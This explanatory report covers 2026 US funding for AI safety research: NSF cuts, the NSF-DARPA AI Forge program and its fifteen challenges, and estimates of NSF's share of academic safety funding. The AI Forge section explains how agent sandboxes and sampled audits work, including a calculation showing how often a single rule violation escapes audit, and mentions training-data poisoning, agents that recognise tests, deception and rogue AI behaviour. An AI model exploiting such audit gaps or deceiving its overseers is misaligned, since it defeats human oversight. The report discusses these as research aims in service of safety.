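The House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 on May 13, 2026, to approve $7.0 billion for NSF, 20% below the 2026 budget (O'Toole, *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Spending Bill With NSF Cut*). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not produce its draft until November 12, six weeks into the new fiscal year. The draft proposed a modest increase (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). The previous year's final figure was closer to the Senate's than to the House's, according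 to Scientific American, so a budget near the current level seems more likely than a 20% cut.

The House and Senate had not agreed by the second half of November, and the stopgap law that funds the government expires on December 11. They also have to decide how strictly to limit agencies' discretion over the money, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The foundation campaigns for research funding and wants stronger rules against delaying or redirecting it. Those rules could matter as much to NSF applicants as the total budget, because Congress kept the research account level in 2026 and NSF still made thousands fewer awards.

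The pause on the White House's rewrite of the grant regulations ends on the same day. Under the proposed rules, political appointees would check that research grants advance the president's policy priorities.

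## AI Forge, the joint program of NSF and DARPA

In June 2026, while its ordinary awards were falling, NSF announced AI Forge, another program on making AI systems reliable. NSF's partners are the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the armed forces, and a center at NIST that tests advanced AI models.

### Origins in the AI Action Plan

The idea comes from America's AI Action Plan, the White House strategy of July 2025. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the main guide for researchers who want to apply, quotes the recommendation behind the program. It was for DARPA to lead a technology program, in collaboration with NSF and the NIST center, in three areas:

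- **Interpretability** means making an AI system's behavior and decisions understandable to people.
- **Control** means getting a system to do reliably what people intend, and being able to correct it when it doesn't.
- **Adversarial robustness** means that a system keeps working as intended when someone deliberately attacks it.

The plan also recommended that NIST work with industry on ways to measure AI systems. NIST runs a consortium of companies and universities for this purpose, and in 2026 it removed "Safety" from the consortium's name, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The testing center, which the Biden administration founded as the AI Safety Institute, had already lost the word in 2025, when the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it was called the Center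 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The center may also lose three senior officials. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that they will move to the White House and work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. It is unclear whether this affects the center's work on AI Forge.

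In January 2026, the partners held a workshop with eight leading AI companies, which DARPA did not name, and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. They agreed on 15 research challenges. DARPA's description of the workshop mentions no university researchers, although universities are supposed to do the research.

### The fifteen challenges

| Interpretability | Control | Robustness to attack |
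|---|---|---|
| Finding the internal causes of a model's behavior | Models that know when they are unsure and ask a person | Resisting manipulated training data |
| Tracing failures that develop over many steps, from the outside | Recording where every part of a system came from | Defending against attackers who adapt |
| Automating explanations | Secure sandboxes for AI agents | Protecting groups of agents when some are compromised |
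| Explaining the plans and actions of agents | Correcting an agent while it is running | Protecting systems that keep learning |
| Evaluating AI systems that do science | Tests that predict performance in real use | Benchmarks for resistance to attack |

The first interpretability challenge is to distinguish correlation from cause. Suppose a model ranks intercepted messages for an analyst, and a number inside it is high whenever a message mentions a port. That number may have no effect on the ranking. To find out, a researcher has to change it and see whether the ranking changes, as in the Eiffel Tower experiment described earlier. So far, researchers have mostly done such experiments as proofs of concept. DARPA wants tools that let a system's users predict how it will behave under stress, which is harder because an explanation that holds for ordinary messages may fail for unusual ones.

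In the control area, a sandbox is a closed environment that limits what an AI agent can read, change and send. DARPA tells designers to assume that the agent may not be trustworthy, because training may have given it the wrong goals or it may behave unpredictably on long tasks. Checking every action before it happens would be safest but slow. If each check takes two seconds, checking 1,000 actions takes about 33 minutes.

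One option DARPA suggests is to require advance approval only for high-stakes actions. If there are 20 of these, the agent waits for 40 seconds in total, and the sandbox simply records the other 980 actions. An auditor can check a random sample of them later. If each has a 5% chance of being in the sample and 50 of them broke the rules, the auditor finds at least one violation with a probability of

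1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

A single violation would go undetected 95% of the time. The method therefore works only if every action that could do serious damage by itself is on the high-stakes list, and someone has to write that list in advance. Engineers face the same difficulty when they try to apply Simplex to AI agents.

One challenge in the robustness area concerns attackers who plant examples in a model's training data. DARPA considers it practically impossible to check all the data for a model trained on much of the internet, and even a few manipulated files can create a hidden weakness. DARPA therefore asks for ways to limit the damage, such as a provable bound on how much suspect data can influence a model.

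One simple way to get such a bound is to divide the training images into 100 separate parts, train a model on each, and use the models' most common answer. Suppose 70 models classify a photo as a truck and 30 as a tank. An attacker who slipped in ten images can have influenced at most ten models, so at least 60 would have chosen "truck" without the attack, and the result would have been the same. But training 100 large language models this way would be extremely expensive, and each would get only 1% of the data.

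Several of the challenges are close to the concerns of people who worry about advanced AI. DARPA wants research on models that learn a goal in training and pursue it badly in new situations, and on agents that recognize when they are being tested. It also asks for tests for deception and ways to contain an automated scientist that shows "rogue behavior". The SLES workshop's agenda had very little on such problems, so in this respect the military program is closer to Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding SLES than much of SLES was.

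DARPA promised to revise the list every six months. By late November 2026 it had replaced the 15 challenges with nine, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the home page of the program's online platform. The new list has a fourth area, assurance, which means justifying continued trust in a system as conditions change. It also has a challenge on controlling AI systems that do research and development on their own. Manipulated training data and continual learning no longer have their own headings, though they may fit under broader ones.

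### How the program chooses and pays for projects

DARPA's *Request for Information* (2026) invited universities to describe their abilities by June 22, three weeks after it appeared. Each university could send only one response, which a senior administrator had to approve. The University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* (2026) required researchers to describe their achievements to the research office in at most 250 words.

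The program is organized as a forum of universities, companies and government agencies. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating universities in August 2026. They include Harvard, UCLA and Berkeley, where NSF had cut off grants, and 12 of the 15 universities in the first round of SLES. Being listed shows only that a university is interested. The list also includes 13 government sponsors, including the Army, the Navy and US Cyber Command, but no AI companies.

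The nonprofit Riverside Research administers the forum. For each funding cycle, it publishes a call and collects proposals of up to five pages, each on one challenge. A Governing Council invites some teams to a Pitch Day and then chooses the winners. It is unclear who sits on the council. The winners negotiate a subcontract with Riverside Research instead of receiving an NSF grant, so NSF's rules on terminating grants would probably not apply to them directly.

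DARPA expected projects to cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more and to last up to a year. In the first cycle, the limit per project was $1.5 million, including overhead but not cloud computing. DARPA anticipated "several" awards a year. Five awards at the first-cycle limit would cost $7.5 million, somewhat less than the $10 million a year planned for SLES. The program's actual budget and NSF's share of it are unknown.

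No project is known to have received money by December 2026. The first cycle had closed by late August, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, and at that time the platform showed no active projects. On November 25, its home page listed no awards and still gave October 23 as the release date for the next schedule. Some teams may have won awards and still be negotiating, or DARPA may not have announced the winners.

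### How AI Forge differs from SLES

| | SLES | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | NSF set general requirements, and teams chose the system and the harm | Agencies and companies agreed on specific challenges |
| Who chooses the projects | NSF, after peer review | The Governing Council, after a technical review and a pitch |
| Who may apply | Universities and nonprofit research organizations | US universities and military academies |
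| Limit on proposals | One per investigator at each deadline | One per university in each cycle |
| Who may lead | No citizenship requirement | US citizens and permanent residents |
| Deliberate attacks | Excluded as a focus | One of the main areas |
| Frontier models and computing | Not provided | Cloud computing and model credits |
| Results | Ordinary scientific publication | Fundamental research, with open-source licenses |
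| Length | Up to three or four years | 12 months |
| Size | Up to $800,000 or $1.5 million | Up to $1.5 million in the first cycle |

The largest SLES and AI Forge grants are both $1.5 million, but an AI Forge team has to spend the money much faster. A four-year SLES project with that amount had $375,000 a year, while an AI Forge team could spend all of it in its only year. This suits a group that already has a method and needs people and computers to try it on a large model, but not a group starting from scratch. The Illinois team that adapted Simplex set aside its whole first year for development and planning. Under AI Forge, it would have had to demonstrate its results to the Governing Council by the end of that year.

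A doctoral student needs about five years of support, so a professor who hires one for an AI Forge project has to find other funding for the years the award doesn't cover. A team can apply again in a later cycle, but only if its idea fits that cycle's challenges.

AI Forge allows each university only one proposal per cycle, which burdens universities with several strong groups. The University of Pennsylvania won two SLES projects in the first round, but it could not have submitted both to AI Forge in the same cycle. Its researchers could still have joined another university's team, since such partnerships don't count toward the limit.

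Including attackers is a clear improvement for research on chatbots and agents. For example, a team studying an email assistant can now treat hidden instructions in the emails as the main problem.

### Access to models and neglected problems

Matthew Marge, who manages the program at DARPA, argued that companies have the large models and computers, while universities have the time for deep research and train the next generation. In NSF's announcement, he said the research he wants is "difficult to pursue in either environment alone" because it needs both. Erwin Gianchandani, who leads NSF's technology directorate, made a similar argument and added that the intelligence agencies contribute real uses for the research.

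How far this holds depends on the kind of access the teams get. GovSignals told first-cycle applicants to estimate the computing or "model credits" they needed, and credits often pay only for sending questions to a model and receiving answers. That would be enough to trace an agent's failures from the outside. To find the internal causes of a model's behavior, researchers would still need an open model, as they do at NDIF, though the program could pay for the computers.

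DARPA also argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. This is convincing for some of the work, since few commercial customers need an agent that moves between databases with different levels of secrecy without leaking information between them. It is less convincing for sandboxes or defenses against adaptive attackers, which banks also need. For those, the earlier argument about knowledge that competitors can also use is stronger, and the open-source licenses fit it well.

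Some people in AI safety have welcomed the program. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many of them discuss their work, reproduces Marge's letter to universities. The post's introduction calls the program's work "a crucial step" toward getting alignment research into government and military systems. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. For those who expect armed forces to use advanced AI anyway, it is better that those forces can understand and stop it.

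The nearly 130 responses from universities are weak evidence of an urgent national demand, although DARPA's *AI Forge*, the program's web page, presents them as proof of one. A response took at most eight pages and committed the university to nothing. Because responding was so easy and NSF was making thousands fewer awards than in earlier years, many universities would have answered almost any call for AI research that summer.

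### Military priorities, publication and foreign researchers

AI Forge has no prominent public critics, but its documents give reasons for concern. The first is whose safety the research is meant to protect. DARPA defines control as reliably carrying out human intent, which in practice usually means the operator's intent. A military drone that always obeys its operator is under control by this definition, even if it is dangerous to everyone on the ground. By contrast, a team in SLES could devote its whole project to the safety of bystanders, as in the delivery drone example.

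DARPA also assumes answers to some questions that a safety researcher might want to leave open. Systems that keep learning after deployment can adapt to new conditions, but an attacker can feed them bad data for as long as they run. In its challenge on these systems, DARPA assumes that the benefits outweigh the risks. A researcher who suspects that they are too dangerous for some military uses would have trouble proposing a project to test that. Similarly, DARPA wants sandboxes that contain an agent "without degrading mission effectiveness", although a safer sandbox may well be slower.

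Civilian problems get little attention in AI Forge unless they overlap with military ones. Research on chatbots that harm users' mental health, or on hospital risk software that works badly for some patients, would be hard to fit into the program's challenges. NSF can fund such work elsewhere, as it does at ARIA. The concern is greater if AI Forge takes money from NSF's open programs, but whether it does is not known.

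The publication rules are more open than one might expect from a defense program. GovSignals told applicants that their work had to qualify as fundamental research, which US policy defines as research whose results are normally published and shared. Teams should release what they produce under a permissive license such as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and change the software. However, in its request for information, DARPA had asked universities whether they could handle classified research and controlled but unclassified information, and had given publication restrictions as an example of contract terms that can delay an agreement. This doesn't show that DARPA plans to restrict publication, but later cycles could be less open. An early test would be whether a team that finds a serious weakness in a military system can publish it.

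Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead an AI Forge project. Other foreign researchers can work on one, even as technical lead, but each needs government approval before the pitch. All non-citizens, including permanent residents, must submit a justification, a security form and two identification documents.

A professor with six doctoral students, four of them from abroad, could put all six on the proposal and wait for approval if the team advances to Pitch Day. But if approval comes late for the student who wrote most of the code, the team has to pitch without her. It would be simpler to put only the two American students on the project, and many professors will probably do so. Because a large share of computer science doctoral students in the United States are foreign, that would keep many capable people out of this research without any formal ban.

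### Safety research under ordinary NSF grants

Researchers whose work doesn't fit AI Forge can still apply for ordinary NSF grants, which generally last several years and let them choose their own questions. Such grants support, for example, a Cornell project on controlling generative models and an Illinois project called VERITAS. VERITAS has $896,000 in funding, slightly more than the limit for a Foundation project in SLES. It is unclear how many new safety grants NSF has made since the terminations began.

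NSF's overall spending is little help in estimating the number. NSF's page *Super Intelligence* puts the agency's investments in the field at over $700 million a year, but that includes AI for other sciences, training, and studies of the economic effects. The page used the term "artificial intelligence" until September 29, 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to use "super intelligence". Anyone searching for new safety grants may soon have to try both terms. A week after the order, NSF's link for finding "funding in SI" still ran a search for "artificial intelligence".

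## How much academic safety research depended on NSF, and what was lost

Neither NSF nor the federal statistics on universities give a total for safety research, so any estimate of NSF's share involves some guesswork. NSF probably provided around 40% of the money for university research on safe AI in the narrow sense, and at least half of the outside money for basic research on trustworthy AI in the broad sense. On the narrow definition, academic safety research lost roughly $25 million in fiscal 2025 and 2026. Most of that is money SLES would have awarded if it had continued, and very little comes from the terminations.

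### NSF's share of the money

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of NSF, collects good statistics on computer science as a whole. *Federal obligations for basic research performed at higher education institutions* covers what agencies committed to universities for basic research. *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures* covers what universities spent from federal sources on all research and development. *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population* also includes spending funded by companies, foundations, states and the universities themselves.

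| Computer science at universities, fiscal 2024 | Total, $ million | From NSF, $ million | NSF's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal money for basic research | 894 | 722 | 81% |
| All federal research and development money | 2,597 | 910 | 35% |
| Research and development money from all sources | 3,956 | 910 | 23% |

Defense Department funding accounts for most of the gap between 81% and 35%. The department committed only $99 million to basic research in computer science, but universities spent $1,151 million of its money on computer science overall, which was more than they spent from NSF.

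The 81% figure is probably a little too high. The agencies reported that the health department funded no basic research in computer science, but universities reported spending $214 million of the department's money in the field. The agencies and universities evidently classify medical computing differently. If half of that $214 million paid for basic research, NSF's share would be 72%.

The higher figure is more accurate for proofs about neural networks and experiments on the internals of language models, which are mostly basic research. It is less accurate for robot safety, which is often studied in engineering departments. In electrical engineering, NSF provided 18% of federal research money and the Defense Department provided 60%. Many SLES investigators came from control theory and neighboring fields, so they could also seek Defense Department funding, at least for work the armed forces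 find useful.

SLES was a small program. Its $10 million a year was about 3% of the $342 million that CISE planned to spend on AI in fiscal 2024, and 1% of CISE's total budget. If Open Philanthropy paid a quarter of the $10 million, NSF's own share was $7.5 million a year, or about 2% of CISE's AI money. But a program of $10 million a year would be large for a foundation. Nonprofit organizations gave universities $110 million for all computer science research in fiscal 2024, and companies gave $188 million.

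### Narrow and broad estimates

For safety research in the narrow sense, one can add up the programs whose budgets are known. On NSF's side, this gives about $10 million a year:

- $7.5 million for SLES, without the private contribution.
- A little over $1 million for TRAILS, if a quarter to a third of its $4 million a year goes to narrow safety research.
- About $1 million for NDIF, if half of the experiments on it look for the causes of harmful behavior.

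Schmidt Sciences runs the largest known private program. Its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists 47 projects but not their budgets. If each cost between $300,000 and $500,000 over two years, which is a guess, the program spent $7 million to $12 million a year. The privately funded quarter of SLES adds $2.5 million a year. Open Philanthropy also funded some university groups directly. Good Ventures' *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research* (2024) records $1 million over two years for Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, who study whether language models form an internal picture of the user and of themselves. Private funding therefore totals $10 million to $15 million a year, which would make NSF's share 40% to 50%.

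This sum leaves out some of NSF's funding and some of everyone else's. NSF also funds safety research through ordinary grants. If just 3% of CISE's other AI money went to such work, that would add $10 million a year and raise NSF's share to around 60%. The sum also omits most of the university grants from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), as well as grants from AI companies, the Defense Department, and the British and Canadian governments. Their totals are uncertain. If they came to $20 million a year, NSF's share would be just under 40% with its ordinary grants and under 25% without them. So 40% is a reasonable middle figure, but the true share could be anywhere from a quarter to two thirds.

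If universities fund trustworthy AI research, in the broad sense, the same way they fund other basic research in computer science, NSF provides an estimated 81% of the federal money for it. Counting all $502 million that universities received for computer science from states, companies, nonprofits and other outside sources as if it had also paid for basic research gives a lower limit for NSF's share of 52% of the combined total.

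Dependence on NSF therefore looks greater under the broad definition, even though the broad field is much larger. Donors who worry about advanced AI have funded the narrow kind of research, so a computer scientist who studies privacy or fairness can expect less money from them. The assumption is weakest for research on medical AI, where the National Institutes of Health (NIH) may be the main funder.

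### Students and postdocs

NCSES asks universities for each student's main source of support. The figures below are for full-time doctoral students in computer science in 2024 and come from NCSES's *Primary source of support for full-time graduate students* and *Detailed primary source of federal support for full-time graduate students*.

| Main source of support | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|
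| The university | 12,613 | 61% |
| NSF | 2,653 | 13% |
| The student | 2,080 | 10% |
| Other federal agencies | 1,992 | 10% |
| Other American sources, such as companies and foundations | 989 | 5% |
| Foreign sources | 277 | 1% |

NSF supports more than half of the doctoral students funded mainly by the federal government, but only about one in eight doctoral students overall. The overall share is similar in electrical engineering (13%) and mechanical engineering (12%), the other departments where one would expect to find robot safety research.

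The one-in-eight figure understates NSF's role because the survey records only one source of support for each student at one moment. A student might teach for two years on university money and then do research for three years on an NSF grant. If the survey were taken in a random year of those five, there would be a 40% chance that it recorded the university as her source of support, even though NSF paid for most of her thesis.

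In fiscal 2024, NSF expected to pay 41,500 graduate students across all fields, about twice the 21,355 whose main source of support was NSF according to the survey. If the same ratio holds in computer science, about 5,200 of the field's doctoral students, or a quarter of the total, received some NSF money that year.

Postdocs are fewer, and their funding is harder to attribute to a particular agency. NCSES counted 1,042 in computer science in 2024. Its *Computer and information sciences postdoctoral appointee* shows that federal money was the main support for 437 of 987 the year before. NCSES's *Detailed primary source of federal support for postdoctoral appointees* reports that NSF is the main source for only 12% of federally supported postdocs across all fields, but NIH dominates that total and funds few computer scientists. If NSF's share of federally supported postdocs in computer science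 is the same as its share of doctoral students, 57%, it supported about 250, again a quarter of the total.

Nobody knows how many of these students and postdocs work on safety.

### Acknowledgments in papers

A third measure of dependence would be the share of safety papers that list NSF as a funder. That share is unknown, and it would be less informative than it sounds.

NSF's share of academic safety research depends on which papers are counted and how credit is divided among funders. Suppose that of 100 safety papers, 40 come from companies alone and 60 have at least one author at a university. If 30 of those 60 acknowledge an NSF grant, NSF supported 30% of all the papers and 50% of the academic ones. Many of the 30 would also have foundation funding for a second student and computing time from a company. If each had three funders and the credit were split equally, NSF's share of the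 academic papers would fall from 50% to 17%. An acknowledgment also doesn't show whether the authors could have written the paper without the grant.

### The losses

The table covers fiscal 2025 and 2026. "Perhaps" marks an estimate by proportion, explained below.

| Kind of loss | Across NSF | In computer science | In safety research, narrow definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminated and not restored | About $762 million, by the June 2026 count | Unknown; $44.6 million in terminations by early May 2025, some of them later restored | Unknown; perhaps $1 million |
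| Terminated and restored | 114 grants in June 2025, then Harvard's from September | Unknown | Unknown; probably Harvard's SLES award |
| Suspended | 280 grants at UCLA, 18 at Berkeley | 65 at UCLA, with about $16 million unspent; Berkeley unknown | Unknown; probably UCLA's SLES award |
| Never awarded | About 6,700 grants | Perhaps 740 | Perhaps 7, worth $4 million |
| Programs not renewed | Unknown | Unknown | SLES, $20 million at its old rate |

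Grant Witness's early summary listed 85 terminated CISE grants worth $44.6 million. SLES and the ordinary safety grants assumed above would together make up about 2% of CISE's budget, and the same share of the terminated grants would be roughly $1 million. The real figure could be lower, given the keywords NSF searched for, or higher, because NSF kept ending grants after early May.

According to AIMBE, NSF made 8,377 awards in fiscal 2025, 21% fewer than the year before, so it made about 10,600 in fiscal 2024. Compared with 2024, NSF made about 2,200 fewer awards in 2025 and, if *Nature*'s forecast of 6,100 was right, about 4,500 fewer in 2026. CISE has about 11% of NSF's budget, so its proportional share of the combined shortfall is about 740 awards. If 1% of those would have been ordinary safety grants, about seven were lost, worth about $4 million at NSF's average of $577,000 per award.

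CISE may have done better than average because the administration favored AI, but it was still affected. In April 2026, awards were running behind even the previous year's, and APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026) reported the same trend in every directorate. NCSES's *Federal budget authority for General science and basic research* shows CISE's research budget falling from $910 million in 2024 to a preliminary $852 million in 2025. That $58 million drop is larger than the combined value of the 85 grants.

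The $20 million figure for SLES assumes two more years of funding at the old rate, which would have supported about 20 more projects. The program had ended on schedule, so this counts as a loss only in comparison with a continued program. NSF might have continued it if the agency had been under less pressure.

The narrow total is therefore about $25 million, or $5 million without SLES. The terminations matter much more under the broad definition, because they targeted subjects such as misinformation and bias. If half of the $44.6 million and a tenth of CISE's 740 missing awards were for trustworthy AI, those losses come to $22 million and $43 million. Adding SLES and a year of AI2ES, the weather institute that NSF did not renew, brings the total to about $90 million. Both fractions are guesses, and the total leaves out misinformation research that NSF funded through its social science directorate.

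### Lost money, lost time and lost people

Despite the 6,700 missing awards, NSF committed about $8.17 billion to grants and fellowships in fiscal 2025, roughly the same as in 2024, according to Briefly's summary of an analysis by the journal *Science*. Much of the money paid for grants up front. Researchers mostly lost new projects that year, and a lab whose existing grant NSF paid off early may have lost nothing.

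Teams whose grants were restored mainly lost time. If NSF terminated Harvard's SLES award in mid-May 2025, the team was without it for at least 16 weeks, about a tenth of a three-year project. The UCLA suspensions lasted only two weeks. Both universities could get their remaining balances back, but the teams may have lost postdocs in the meantime. This is a particular risk with foreign researchers, because someone whose visa depends on the job may have to leave the country when the funding stops. In 2023, 62% of computer science postdocs were on temporary visas.

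NSF's planning figures suggest that support fell proportionally more for postdocs than for graduate students. Between fiscal 2024 and 2025, the number of postdocs NSF expected to support fell 18%, from 5,500 to 4,500. The expected number of graduate students fell only 3%, from 41,500 to the 40,200 in NSF's later plan. These figures are estimates, not counts, and cover all fields. If computer science followed the same pattern, it lost about 45 of its roughly 250 NSF-supported postdocs.

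The narrow loss of $25 million can also be expressed in doctorates. Suppose half of the money would have gone to doctoral students, each costing $100,000 a year with tuition and overhead. It would then have paid for 125 years of study, or 25 doctorates of five years each:

- 20 through SLES.
- Four through the missing ordinary grants.
- One through the terminated grants.

Most of these 25 people probably did not give up on a doctorate. Universities already support most computer science students themselves, often in exchange for teaching. But a student who teaches 20 hours a week has less time for research, and she may switch from safety to another computer science topic that her supervisor can still fund.

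### Was NSF marginal to frontier safety work?

Some people think NSF hardly mattered for the safety of the most advanced systems because companies and nonprofits do most of that work, and there is good evidence for this. Even Schmidt Sciences, which funds academics, writes that the leading AI companies conduct most of the safety research on the largest models. Only two of the first eleven SLES projects were mainly about generative AI, and the program gave nobody access to a frontier model. Without SLES, the companies would probably have trained and tested their chatbots in much the same way.

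The usual reply is that safety is hard to monetize, as the SLES workshop's participants argued in *Science of Safe AI*. Schmidt Sciences makes the same argument. Both had an interest in making it, since most of the participants depend on grants and Schmidt Sciences was explaining its own program. The argument is still convincing for some kinds of result, such as the Harvard proof that strong watermarks are impossible. A company that sells watermarking has no reason to fund such a proof, though everyone who might rely on a watermark benefits from it. But SLES probably paid for little of that work, so the proof is better evidence of the value of academic research than of the value of SLES.

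The workshop's participants also thought a dedicated program would get specialists from different fields to work together, which an ordinary grant to one laboratory doesn't do. But a foundation could organize such a program just as well as NSF could.

The other common reply is that universities train the people whom companies later hire. By this argument, NSF matters even apart from its safety programs, because someone who spent five years on an NSF grant for verifying computer chips can move to verifying neural networks. No count of safety grants would include her. But the same grants also train people who make models more capable or who never work on AI, and it is unclear how many of the companies' safety researchers NSF once supported. This is a good argument for keeping CISE's budget, but a weaker one for having a program like SLES.

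The disagreement is partly about what counts as safety research. The skeptics are mostly right about work on the newest chatbots. They are wrong about most of trustworthy AI in the broad sense, and about research on safety guarantees for robots and other physical systems, where SLES spent most of its money and where NSF and the Defense Department are the obvious funders.

### Whether other funders have filled the gap

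A few donors could replace SLES funding. Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* describes a call from Schmidt Sciences with a deadline of May 17, 2026. The call offered grants of up to $1 million and grants of $1 million to $5 million or more, each lasting one to three years. Two $5 million grants would match a year of SLES funding. Schmidt Sciences said it was most interested in the larger grants and preferred teams from several laboratories. It is unclear how many grants it has made.

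However, the money covers different research. The call is about frontier systems: why models learn goals that fail under pressure, how to measure this, and how to oversee systems that outperform people. Judging by their titles, only one of the 47 earlier projects is specifically about robots. A few others are close to the methods of SLES, including one on conformal guarantees for language models and one on the formal verification of software. A language model expert who missed out on an NSF grant in 2025 could therefore apply here, and the call would fit their work better than SLES did. The Illinois team, with its backup controller for cars, would have found it much harder to fit the call.

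It is also unclear whether this money was a response to the disruption at NSF. Schmidt Sciences had published a safety research agenda in 2024, before the terminations, and would presumably have funded much of the same work anyway. A funder fills a gap only if it gives more than it had planned to. Coefficient Giving may have done so, since it no longer pays for a quarter of SLES, but confirming this would require comparing its current university grants with those of 2023 and 2024.

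Researchers cannot easily turn to other federal agencies instead. AI Forge had made no known awards by late 2026 and provides funding for only a year at a time. NIH, where a medical AI researcher might apply, had made about 10,000 awards by April 2026, compared with around 18,000 by the same point in earlier years.

Private funding would have to grow a lot to replace the lost NSF money for trustworthy AI in the broad sense. The estimated loss of $90 million over two years is $45 million a year, about 40% of what nonprofits gave universities for computer science in 2024. Donors would also have to fund research on fairness or misinformation, which safety funders mostly have not done.

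The gap could become much larger if Congress accepts the fiscal 2027 budget request, which would cut the number of graduate students NSF supports by 68%. If computer science were cut by the same percentage, about 1,800 doctoral students would lose NSF as their main source of support. Companies, foundations and other American sources outside the federal government and the universities now support 989, so they would have to almost triple that number to make up the difference.
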